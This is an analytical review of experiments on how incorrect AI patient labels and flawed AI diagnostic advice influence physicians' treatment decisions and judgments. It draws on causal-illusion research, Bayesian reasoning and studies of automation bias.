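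Ng and colleagues also asked participants how often shocks occurred with the light on and with it off. When the light was on in three-quarters of cases, participants estimated that shocks occurred 45% of the time without it, but the true rate was 75%. Physicians in Experiment 2 may have similarly underestimated how often high-labeled patients recovered without the drug, since they left only six or seven of them untreated. But they left about 19 low-labeled patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover. They had plenty of opportunity to learn that these patients got better without the drug, yet they still rated the drug as close to moderately effective.

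People can also know both rates and fail to compare them. In the second experiment by Ng and colleagues, participants saw equal numbers of cases with the light on and off. They estimated the chance of a shock at 53% with the light on and 47% with it off, close to the true 50% for both, yet still tended to believe that the light caused shocks. Vinas and colleagues did not ask physicians to estimate recovery rates with and without the drug. Those estimates would have shown whether physicians overlooked the untreated patients who recovered or noticed them but disregarded them.

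### Did treating more patients raise the ratings?

If treating more patients made the drug look better, physicians who treated more patients in a group should have rated the drug higher for that group. Vinas and colleagues tested this with correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Correlation between treatment rate and effectiveness judgment | High-labeled patients | Low-labeled patients |
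|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.147 (not significant) | 0.4 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.234 | 0.568 |

The relationship was stronger for low-labeled patients in both experiments. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation in one measure associated with variation in the other, was 16% for low-labeled patients and 2% for high-labeled patients in Experiment 1. In Experiment 2, it was 32% and 5%.

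Vinas and colleagues conclude that ratings for high-labeled patients in Experiment 1 did not depend on how many of them a physician treated. But most physicians treated nearly all of these patients, and a correlation tends to be weak when one of the two measures varies little. Treatment rates for low-labeled patients varied about twice as much, so an effect of similar size in both groups could have been harder to see among high-labeled patients.

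The correlations fit the idea that treating more patients raised the ratings, but Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations do not prove it. Physicians' opinions of the drug could instead have affected how many patients they treated. Physicians gave their ratings at the end but formed opinions throughout the task, and those who thought the drug worked had reason to use it more. Trust in the label could also have affected both measures. A physician who doubted the AI would have treated more low-labeled patients and rated the drug higher for them than one who trusted it. That would produce a positive correlation even if the number of patients treated had no effect on opinions.

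Separating these possibilities requires controlling how often patients receive the drug, as Yarritu and Matute did. In their first experiment, 51 internet users treated 100 fictitious patients, 80% of whom recovered with or without the drug. The researchers told half of the participants that eight of ten earlier patients who took the drug had recovered, and told the other half that eight of ten who had *not* taken it had recovered. Both statements were true, but they created different expectations. The first group treated 74% of patients and rated the drug at 65, while the second treated 45% and rated it at 45. When Yarritu and Matute adjusted for treatment rates, the 20-point difference in ratings shrank to less than 1 point.

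In their second experiment, 114 other internet users received the same two kinds of information but could not choose whom to treat. They watched a series of patients in which either 80% or 50% took the drug. People who saw more treated patients rated the drug higher, but the information they had read beforehand made no detectable difference. Expectations seem to have affected ratings in the first experiment by changing how often people gave the drug.

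If the AI's labels worked in the same way, physicians who had to treat both groups equally often would have rated the drug about the same for both, but there are reasons to expect different ratings. Yarritu and Matute changed only one sentence in the instructions and deliberately kept the difference subtle, whereas the AI's label was a direct claim about how well the drug would work and appeared with every patient. The physicians also rated the two groups on the same screen, which may have prompted some of them to give different answers.

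### The 2025 study: what happened when budgets differed

In their 2025 study, Vinas and colleagues gave people a reason to treat more or fewer patients. The participants were not physicians, and the instructions did not attribute the labels to an AI. In the first experiment, 99 internet users had to heal as many of 60 patients as possible while managing a budget efficiently. The labels were wrong, and the drug worked exactly as it later did in the physicians' Experiment 1.

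Vinas and colleagues randomly assigned 47 participants to a scarce budget and 52 to an ample one. A bar on the screen shrank with every dose, by one-sixtieth of its length in the scarce condition and one six-hundredth in the ample one. Both budgets were large enough to treat all 60 patients, but the researchers expected the impression of scarcity to make people save the drug for high-labeled patients. They expected people with ample budgets to treat both groups alike and so discover that the drug worked equally well for both.

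As expected, participants with scarce budgets treated high-labeled patients about as often as those with ample budgets did, but gave the drug to far fewer low-labeled patients. They also rated the drug lower for low-labeled patients than participants with ample budgets did.

People with ample budgets treated the two groups at similar rates, as expected, but still rated the drug as more effective for high-labeled patients. The gap between their ratings was about 0.7 standard deviations across participants. The gap in the physicians' Experiment 1 was about the same size, although the physicians had treated the two groups very differently. These results are the best evidence that a label can influence people's judgments directly, not only by changing whom they treat. Vinas and colleagues think the participants with ample budgets relied more on what they had read about the patients in the instructions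 than on what they had seen.

People with ample budgets did, however, give the drug slightly more often to high-labeled patients. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.155), but it would have been without the correction (p ≈ 0.04). It was about 0.3 standard deviations, less than half the gap in ratings, so it probably accounts for only part of that gap.

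Their second experiment, like the physicians' Experiment 2, tested a drug that did not work. The participants were 170 psychology students, 91 with a scarce budget and 79 with an ample one. The labels were now "sensitive" and "non-sensitive". This time both budget groups gave the drug less often to patients labeled non-sensitive and rated it less effective for them. The gaps were larger among students with a scarce budget.

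Scarcity also made some ratings more accurate. Students with a scarce budget gave the useless drug to fewer "non-sensitive" patients and rated it closer to zero for them. They treated "sensitive" patients about as often as the other students did, and their ratings for those patients were no more accurate. Using the drug less in only one group reduced the illusion there but increased the difference between the ratings for the two groups.

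Vinas and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one factor's effect on another passes through a third, to test whether the budget affected ratings by changing how many patients people treated. For low-labeled patients, they concluded that this explained the budget's entire effect in both experiments. The budget had not affected ratings for high-labeled patients, so there was no effect to explain.

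The word "entirely" is too strong. In the experiment with students, treatment rates accounted for about 62% of the budget's estimated effect, and the rest fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). In the experiment with internet users, at least one of the published figures must be wrong. The part of the effect that passes through treatment and the part that does not should sum to the total, but 0.682 and 0.060 sum to 0.742, and the reported total is −0.393.

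The analysis also measured only the effect of the budget, because it compared people with different budgets who were rating patients with the same label. The physicians' results raise a broader question about the effect of the label. Since the researchers assigned budgets at random, the budgets must have caused the differences in treatment and ratings. But participants still decided how many patients to treat, so the link between treatment and ratings is open to the same doubts as the physicians' correlations.

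Although the physicians had no budget to manage, they gave the working drug much less often to low-labeled patients, unlike the internet users with ample budgets. The two studies differed in too many ways to say why. For example, the 2025 participants in the ample condition read in their instructions that there was usually money left over, which may have encouraged them to treat everyone.

Vinas and colleagues also point out that they never tested a correct label, where one group really did benefit more. If the gap between people's ratings of the drug for each group had been the same in that case, that would suggest they were relying mostly on the label. A much larger gap would suggest they had learned something from the patients' outcomes, though not enough to overcome a wrong label.

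## How strong the contradicting evidence was, and whether deference was reasonable

Vinas and colleagues write that the physicians in Experiment 2 mistakenly believed both the AI's classification and that a useless drug worked. The mistake about the drug was easier to avoid. Judging the drug took one comparison, between treated and untreated patients, while judging the labels meant making that comparison for each label and then comparing the two results. Every comparison adds uncertainty, so 60 patients might be enough to judge the drug but too few to judge the labels.

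Vinas and colleagues say that the recovery rates gave participants enough information to see that the AI was wrong, but they did not calculate how precise that information was. The calculations below, which are not theirs, assume a hypothetical physician who treated the average number of patients in each group and saw exactly the programmed recovery rates. Real physicians probably saw similar rates. In the 2025 study whose task they adapted, Vinas and colleagues designed the program to keep outcomes near the intended frequencies and confirmed afterward that it had done so.

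### The evidence against the labels

A standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance. For the difference between two rates, Penn State's *9.1.1*, a lesson on confidence intervals, gives this formula:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

Here p₁ is the recovery rate of treated patients and n₁ is their number, while p₀ and n₀ are the same figures for untreated patients. In Experiment 1, the average physician treated 26.8 of the 30 high-labeled patients and left 3.2 untreated. The sum under the root is

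0.7 × 0.3 / 26.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 3.2 = 0.0078 + 0.0500 = 0.0578

and its square root is 0.240, or 24 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, 47 points. For the low-labeled patients, 16.7 treated and 13.3 untreated, the sum is 0.0246 and the margin is 31 points.

To get the margin for the difference between the two ΔPs, add the two sums before taking the root:

√(0.0578 + 0.0246) = 0.287, and 1.96 × 0.287 = 0.56

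The physician would have seen the drug add 50 points in both groups. The margin of error on the difference between groups is 56 points, so the drug could have been much better or much worse for high-labeled patients than for the other group. The physicians' average ratings for the two groups differed by 18.5 points, well within that margin. In Experiment 2, the margin is 52 points and the ratings differed by about 20. Physicians could not have ruled out differences of that size from the patients they saw.

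The three high-labeled patients whom the average physician left untreated account for most of the uncertainty in Experiment 1 (0.0500 of the total of 0.0824). Treating exactly half of each group would have reduced the margin only to 44 points. Even with that split, it would take about 330 patients to reduce the margin to 18.5 points.

The label concerned how patients respond to the drug, so a physician might have assumed that untreated patients in both groups recover equally often. The physician would then need to compare only the treated patients, which reduces the margin in Experiment 1 to 28 points, or to 23 if the physician had treated all 60 patients. A margin of 23 points is still too wide to rule out a gap of 18.5 points, though it would rule out a gap of 40.

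The label, not chance, made the ratings lean toward the high-labeled patients, either directly or through the treatment choices it prompted. If the physicians had gone only by the outcomes and chance had misled them, about as many would have favored one group as the other, and the average ratings would have been nearly equal. But the margins show that a physician who already trusted the label saw little that should have overturned that trust.

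### The evidence against the drug

The same formula gives a different result for the drug itself. Each range in the table is the observed ΔP plus or minus its 95% margin.

| | Treated / untreated | Observed ΔP | 95% range | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, high-labeled | 26.8 / 3.2 | 50 | 3 to 97 | 69.5 |
| Experiment 1, low-labeled | 16.7 / 13.3 | 50 | 19 to 81 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2, high-labeled | 23.5 / 6.5 | 0 | −40 to 40 | 67.6 |
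| Experiment 2, low-labeled | 11.0 / 19.0 | 0 | −34 to 34 | 47.2 |

In Experiment 1, both ratings fall inside the range. In Experiment 2, both fall outside it, by 28 points for high-labeled patients and 13 for low-labeled ones. The ratings of the useless drug were 3.3 and 2.7 standard errors away from the observed ΔP. In both experiments, the gap between the ratings for the two labels was within one standard error of the observed difference. If "effective" means ΔP, as Vinas and colleagues intended, the evidence against the drug was much stronger than the evidence against the label.

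A physician could have estimated the drug's effect even more precisely by ignoring the labels and looking at all 60 patients together, about 34 or 35 of whom were treated. The margin of error would then have been 23 points. Also, since 70% of untreated patients recovered, no drug could have added more than 30 points, so an effect of 47 or 68 points was impossible.

Data from sixty patients could not show that the effect was exactly zero. A cautious physician might have concluded that the drug added nothing, or perhaps 10 or 20 points, and a rating in that range would have been hard to criticize.

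*Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2019) tested whether seeing more patients corrects people's ratings of a useless drug. In the experiment, 150 psychology students viewed the records of patients with a fictitious disease. Three-quarters of the patients took the drug, and three-quarters recovered whether they took it or not. Half of the students rated the drug after 48 patients and the other half after 288. The two groups gave similar ratings, although by the formula above the margin of error on the drug's effect shrinks from 28 points to 12. The evidence that the extra patients made no difference was moderate (a Bayes factor of 5.4).

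This result contradicts the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard model of learning. In simulations of that model by Barberia and colleagues, the illusion fades with experience. The result also suggests that a shortage of evidence is not the main reason people overrate useless drugs. The error doesn't require an AI, since the students saw no labels. In *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, a group of ordinary participants gave a useless drug an average rating of 53, although 88% of the participants attributed untreated patients' recoveries to the disease clearing up by itself. The physicians' ratings of 47 and 68 lie on either side of that figure.

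### Weak points in these calculations

The formula is an approximation meant for larger groups. Penn State recommends it only when each group contains at least ten successes and ten failures, and none of the groups in either experiment does. In Experiment 1, the untreated high-labeled patients would include fewer than one recovery on average. For small samples, a Macmillan statistics text recommends alternatives such as the "plus four" estimate, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group. With that correction, the margins in Experiment 2 shrink by two to four points, but both ratings of the useless drug still fall outside the range and the gaps between the labels still fall inside it.

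Some physicians also had far better evidence than others, because treatment rates for low-labeled patients had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points in both experiments. A physician who gave the drug to every high-labeled patient could not calculate ΔP for that group.

A more serious difficulty is that the physicians may not have understood "effective" as ΔP. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, compare ΔP with another measure, causal power, which counts only the patients whom the drug had a chance to help:

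causal power = ΔP / (1 − recovery rate without the drug)

Suppose a physician read the rating as the percentage of patients cured by the drug among those who would otherwise have stayed ill. In Experiment 1, this is 0.5 / 0.8, so the physician should have answered about 63 instead of 50. In Experiment 2, the correct answer is still zero, but the evidence for it is weaker. A rating of 47 for low-labeled patients would mean that the drug raises their recovery rate from 70% to 84%. The average physician gave the drug to 11 of these patients and saw about eight recover. If the rating had been right, about nine would have recovered, a difference nobody could notice. For high-labeled patients, a rating of 68 implies that about 21 of the 23 or 24 treated patients should have recovered. Only 16 or 17 did, which is harder to put down to bad luck.

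Griffiths and Tenenbaum explain the problem with an example about mice and a chemical that might switch on a gene. If the gene is active in six of eight untreated mice and six of eight treated ones, only two treated mice could have shown an effect, and their failure to do so could be a coincidence. If the gene is active in two of eight in each group, six treated mice could have shown an effect and none did, which is better evidence that the chemical does nothing. Vinas and colleagues chose a high recovery rate to encourage the illusion, which also made it harder to detect that the drug was useless. About seven treated high-labeled patients and three treated low-labeled ones stayed ill, and a physician thinking about causal power had only those ten patients as evidence that the drug had failed.

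People do not seem to use the rating scale to report either ΔP or causal power precisely. In the second experiment by Ng and colleagues, the participants who rated the light at 43 on the one-sided scale also estimated how often shocks occurred, and their estimates implied that the light raised the shock rate by only about 8 percentage points. A physician who rated the useless drug at 47 may likewise have believed its effect was much smaller than 47 points.

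However, the physicians' evidence was thin partly because of their own choices, and they could have tested the drug more evenly. People can learn to do this. According to *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, participants in an earlier experiment who had learned to pay attention to untreated patients gave a useless drug to fewer patients and had a weaker illusion that it worked, but still recognized a drug that did work. Better testing would have helped the physicians in Experiment 2 judge the drug for high-labeled patients, few of whom they left untreated. It would have helped them less in judging the labels, since an even split still leaves a margin of more than 40 points. In Experiment 1, deliberate testing would also have meant leaving more patients untreated, which made each of them much less likely to recover.

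### How far trust in the label should have fallen

Unlike a confidence interval, Bayes' rule takes into account what a physician believed before seeing the data. It multiplies the physician's starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses.

Take a physician in Experiment 1 who considers two possibilities. If the labels are wrong, 70% of treated patients recover in both groups. If they are right, 80% of treated high-labeled patients recover and 60% of treated low-labeled ones. Untreated patients recover 20% of the time either way, so they have no bearing on the choice. The average physician treated about 27 high-labeled patients, of whom 19 recovered and 8 did not, and 17 low-labeled patients, of whom 12 recovered and 5 did not. The likelihood ratio in favor of the labels being wrong is

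(0.7/0.8)¹⁹ × (0.3/0.2)⁸ × (0.7/0.6)¹² × (0.3/0.4)⁵ ≈ 3.1

These outcomes are about 3.1 times as likely if the labels are wrong as if they are right. A physician who began 90% sure of the labels (odds of 9 to 1) should have been about 75% sure after 60 patients (odds of 9 to 3.1). That physician should have kept trusting the labels, but with less confidence.

The answer changes a great deal if the labels promise more. The table repeats the calculation for larger differences between the two groups.

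| Recovery of treated patients if the labels are right | Likelihood ratio against the labels | Trust falls from 80% to | Trust falls from 90% to | Trust falls from 95% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 3 | 57% | 75% | 86% |
| 85% and 55% | 15 | 21% | 37% | 56% |
| 90% and 50% | 244 | 2% | 4% | 7% |

By the end, almost anyone who took "highly sensitive" to mean a 40-point advantage should have abandoned that belief, but someone who took it to mean a 20-point advantage could reasonably have kept it. The instructions said only that highly sensitive patients were expected to improve with higher probability, not how much higher, so the physicians had no definite prediction to check.

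The example makes the evidence look stronger than it was. It assumes that the physician perfectly remembers 60 outcomes seen in random order, knows for certain how untreated patients fare, and has only two hypotheses to choose between. Relaxing any of these assumptions would usually justify a smaller change in belief.

For the same reason, the final ratings cannot show whether the physicians failed to update. Vinas and colleagues did not ask the physicians what they expected before they saw the first patient. If they began by expecting the drug to work 40 points better for high-labeled patients, ending with a gap of 18.5 would mean they had learned a good deal. If they began by expecting a gap of 20, they had learned almost nothing about the labels, but the evidence gave them little reason to change their minds. They failed to update only if they ended up further from the evidence than their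 starting beliefs could justify.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed data from 240 people who used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Before each task, participants said how a single correct or incorrect answer would change their opinion of the AI. The researchers used these responses to estimate how firmly each person held that opinion. After each of the AI's answers, participants learned whether it was right and reported how likely they thought the AI was to be right in future. On average, their reported beliefs moved about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule.

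That average combines cases where the reported belief did not change at all, which were 67.3% of the total, with cases where it moved nearly as far as it should have. Biswas and colleagues warn that people who reported no change may still have learned something, because people round their answers and may not bother to report a small change. Their participants also had an easier task than the physicians, because answer feedback showed them directly when the AI was wrong. If people update only half as much as they should even with that feedback, physicians who had to infer the AI's errors from recoveries would probably fall short too, but a single rating at the end cannot show by how much.

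### The case for deference

Vinas and colleagues consider that the physicians may have been behaving sensibly. Doctors learn to depart from established protocols only for a strong reason. This is usually good policy because a protocol is based on far more patients than one doctor will see. A trial of 1,500 patients, divided evenly between the two labels and between drug and no drug, would have measured the difference between the labels to within about 9 points, while one physician in Experiment 1 could measure it only to within 56. If the AI had been based on such a trial, the physician would have been right to trust it over data from 60 patients.

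The physicians did not know whether such a trial existed. The instructions did not describe the AI as experimental, and the physicians may well have assumed, as Vinas and colleagues suggest, that someone had validated it. But the instructions did describe the drug as unproven, which suggested that the AI had not been validated. Validating a label for treatment benefit requires comparing treated and untreated patients, and a comparison large enough to do that would normally have shown whether the drug worked. The AI might have relied on laboratory findings about the drug, but a physician who thought about it had grounds to regard the labels as provisional.

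The argument also relies on the disease being fictitious, which left the physicians with no medical knowledge to check a label against. For the first patient, the label was the only information they had, and following it was at least as sensible as guessing. That justification weakened as they gained experience treating patients.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) points out that when people do not know how an AI's recommendations relate to the truth, Bayes' rule gives no unique answer without added assumptions about what they believe. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way an AI arrives at its recommendations.) In the paper's experiment, 377 US residents judged from photographs whether people were over 21, then saw an AI's opinion and could revise their answer. Half received details of the AI's accuracy, and half were told nothing about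 it. The physicians also did not know how their AI's recommendations related to the truth, so starting trust of 60% and of 95% were both defensible. The table above shows how much depends on that choice.

Deference can therefore be reasonable even when the advice is wrong. Researchers often call any acceptance of an incorrect recommendation over-reliance, and by that standard every physician who followed the label over-relied. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this standard does not distinguish between misjudging how accurate an AI is in general and failing to use the evidence about the case at hand. They propose comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. Telling people the AI's accuracy may help correct the misjudgment, while better incentives or a clearer display may help people use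 the evidence. Vinas and colleagues' design cannot separate the two problems, because the physicians never learned how accurate the AI was supposed to be.

Vinas and colleagues concede much of this. They write that their findings "cannot completely distinguish between cognitive bias and adaptive behavior" in following the AI. They reply that the physicians should still have seen from the recovery rates that something was wrong, and that at least their effectiveness judgments should have followed the evidence. A doctor can have good reasons to follow a protocol while doubting it. But the rating scale measured how well the physicians thought the drug worked, not what they would do. They could have answered honestly that it seemed to work equally well for everyone, or not at all, without breaking any protocol.

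The reply is weaker where it concerns the labels. A judgment combines prior belief with evidence, so a physician who had good reason to trust the AI could honestly report a difference of 20 points after 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues treat the recovery rates as plainly contradicting the labels. The rates did so across the whole sample, but each physician saw only their own patients.

The reply is much stronger for the useless drug. Trust in the AI might explain a high rating for patients labeled highly sensitive, since that label implies that the drug does something, but it cannot explain the rating for patients labeled "lowly sensitive." That label and the many recoveries without the drug both supported a low rating, yet the average was 47. Causal illusion and the one-sided scale are better explanations than deference.

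Deference is also a poor defense of the treatment decisions in Experiment 1. The drug had no stated cost or side effects, so a smaller expected benefit was no reason to withhold it. By the end of the task, the average physician had seen enough to know that the drug helped patients labeled low-sensitivity, since the 95% range for its effect ran from 19 to 81 points. Physicians had to leave a few of these patients untreated at first to learn this, but leaving 13 of 30 untreated was more than they needed, unless they believed that low sensitivity meant no benefit at all, which the AI had never claimed.

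## Automation bias and whether the word "AI" made the difference

Vinas and colleagues give automation bias as one reason people believe a wrong patient label. They use it to explain their 2025 results, even though nobody had told the participants that the labels came from an AI. Physicians might likewise follow any official-looking label, whoever produced it. The word "AI" might have added nothing, or even made them more cautious.

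### What automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when other information contradicts it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) traces the idea to aviation. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because crews grew complacent. The article cites the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who argued that people with an automated aid are less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have.

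An error of commission occurs when someone acts on automated advice that is wrong. In one study that *Black Box Warning* describes, computers misread electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases it led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. An error of omission occurs when someone misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumor that the software did not mark.

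Medical writers sometimes use these terms inconsistently. The review *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes rejecting a correct diagnosis out of faith in the AI as an omission error, but by the usual definition it is a commission error.

The AI in the 2026 experiments labeled every patient, so the physicians could make only errors of commission. Even a physician who withheld the working drug from a low-labeled patient was acting on a wrong label, not missing a problem that the AI had failed to flag.

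Following wrong advice is not enough to show automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake alone or had good reason to defer. People also accept advice from human authorities without checking it. A hospital physician may adopt a wrong diagnosis from a specialist's referral letter as readily as from a computer. To show that automation matters, researchers have to show that the same advice would have had less influence coming from a person. Many studies of automation bias do not make that comparison.

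### The comparison groups the study lacked

Vinas and colleagues told all 223 physicians that an AI had produced the labels, so their experiments cannot show whether the labels would have influenced the physicians as much without the word "AI".

To test whether the word "AI" mattered, the researchers could have told some physicians that a panel of specialists had classified the patients. If those physicians had favored high-labeled patients just as much, the word "AI" would have made no difference. The experiments had no group without labels to show how often physicians would otherwise give the drug, so it is unclear whether the labels led physicians to treat more of the high-labeled patients, fewer of the low-labeled ones, or both. The experiments also lacked a group with correct labels.

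Matute had used a baseline of this kind before, in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). Participants classified 60 simulated tissue samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. One group saw recommendations from a fictitious AI that was always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells. That group made more mistakes on those samples than the group without the AI, and kept making them after the AI was gone. The comparison shows that the recommendations caused the errors, but not whether a human adviser would have caused fewer.

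A test of the word "AI" would also have needed many physicians. In Experiment 1, the gap between a physician's two effectiveness ratings averaged 18.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 26. With that much variation, a study comparing an AI label with a human label would need about 110 physicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the groups' average gaps, and about 440 in each group to detect a 5-point difference.

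The 2025 study suggests that the word "AI" is not necessary for the effect. But it cannot replace the missing control group, because its participants, task and instructions were all different. Differences between the studies could also have canceled each other out. For example, if physicians are warier of labels than other people are, and the word "AI" makes a label more persuasive, the two studies could produce similar results even though the word mattered.

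Vinas and colleagues offer an explanation that does not involve AI, citing the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who argue that every culture classifies things and that classifications influence people without their noticing. They end the paper by suggesting that an AI recommendation could make the problem worse, because health professionals tend to rely too much on automated systems. Their experiments are compatible with both ideas.

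### The same result from an AI and from a dipstick

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, did vary whether information came from an AI. In late 2025, they recruited 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. Each physician read descriptions of six patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each one, the physician estimated the probability of an infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again.

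Huang and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to receive a result from either a dipstick, a common test that detects signs of white blood cells in urine, or a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's records to predict what a laboratory culture would find. They told both groups that the result had a sensitivity of 80% (it is positive for 80% of infected patients) and a specificity of 60% (it is negative for 60% of uninfected patients). They also asked physicians to assume that the AI tool was clinically approved. Since both results were equally accurate, they should have changed physicians' estimates equally.

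Physicians who saw a dipstick result changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average. Those who saw an AI result changed theirs by 7.6 points (41%) less. Much of the difference came from physicians who barely used the AI. Huang and colleagues classed physicians as non-adopters if the result changed their estimates by less than three points for at least four of the six patients. In the AI group, 34.1% of physicians were non-adopters, versus 6.7% in the dipstick group.

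Bayes' rule shows how large the changes should have been. A positive result is twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (80% against 40%), so it should double the odds of infection. A negative result is three times as likely in an uninfected patient (60% against 20%), so it should cut the odds to a third. The table applies this to a physician who initially puts the chance of infection at 50%, and adds the average responses implied by the researchers' statistical estimates.

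| Estimate after starting at 50% | Bayes' rule | Dipstick | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a positive result | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| After a negative result | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians responded to the dipstick almost exactly as they should have. They responded to a positive AI result nearly as well, but gave a negative one far too little weight. As a result, they were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick (p = 0.037).

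Even physicians who used the AI gave its negative results too little weight, so ignoring the AI does not fully explain the weak response to those results. Huang and colleagues think training explains the difference between the AI and the dipstick. Physicians learn that a negative dipstick of this type is good evidence against infection, but they had no such rule for the AI, and knowing the same two accuracy figures was not enough to replace one.

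Physicians who wrote that they distrusted the tool or could not see how it reached its results were more likely to be non-adopters. One objected that it was only a computer program based on data and not clinical practice. None mentioned legal liability, which seldom falls on individual physicians in Denmark.

In this experiment, physicians trusted a result less when it came from an AI. If the physicians in the 2026 experiments felt the same way, they might have followed the labels even more closely had a human expert supplied them.

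However, Huang and colleagues compared a new AI tool with a test that physicians had used for years. Physicians might have been just as cautious about an unfamiliar blood test, so the result may reflect the tool's novelty more than its use of AI. The Danish physicians also had symptoms, patient histories and their own medical knowledge, whereas the physicians in the 2026 experiments had little besides the label and so had more reason to rely on it.

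Caution about an AI did not stop physicians from, in effect, counting the same evidence twice. For three further patients, every physician saw both an AI result and a dipstick result, which always agreed. Huang and colleagues told some physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing, and told others that the AI had not used it. The two groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount. Under Bayes' rule, the physicians who knew about the overlap should have changed theirs by 7.3 percentage points less.

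### Wrong advice that physicians could have checked

The Danish physicians saw a result that was weak but valid evidence. In other studies, researchers gave physicians wrong advice, along with information that could expose the mistake, but the physicians did not learn afterward how the patients fared.

In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, *NEJM AI*, 2026). The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as ordinary medical resources. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

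*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of those cases. A woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cited an electrical test of the muscles that did not appear in the case. A physician who compared the recommendation with the case could have noticed the problem.

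Physicians offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors. Their leading diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound recommendations. If the errors affected only the other three, reasoning scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed recommendations may have been larger.

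The trial had no group without AI, so it could not separate the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice. The 11.6-point gap includes both, because even a physician who spotted and ignored every error would have missed the correct answers that the other group received. Everyone had also taken the AI course, so the trial could not test whether the course made physicians harder to mislead.

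A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour measured the harm separately. Bihorac reports that 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, and that their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below its unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to help. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI advice likewise pushed health professionals below their unaided accuracy. (That study happened to have 223 participants, the same number as the 2026 experiments.)

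Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate how often physicians would have made the AI's mistakes anyway. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, the assistant also produced diagnoses, but the physician could not see them.

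The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it, and physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (56.9%). It was wrong in 47 consultations where its suggestions were hidden, and physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of those (40.4%). Automation bias cannot explain those 19 matches. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard cases, and a case that misleads an AI can also mislead a physician.

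After statistical adjustment, physicians agreed with the wrong suggestion 17 percentage points more often when they saw it than when it was hidden (95% confidence interval −3 to 37, p = 0.09). The trial was too small to show whether the wrong suggestions influenced physicians. It does show that counting how often physicians agree with a wrong AI can greatly exaggerate automation bias, because without the hidden suggestions for comparison, all 29 matches would have seemed to be caused by the AI.

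Overall, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it, a statistically significant difference after adjustment. The comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because physicians without it could not look anything up, which they could do in an ordinary clinic. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

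### Correct advice that physicians rejected

A physician who never followed an AI would not be misled by its errors but would also gain nothing from its correct answers. Rejecting correct advice, or under-reliance, can therefore do as much harm as over-reliance.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer of a language model called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

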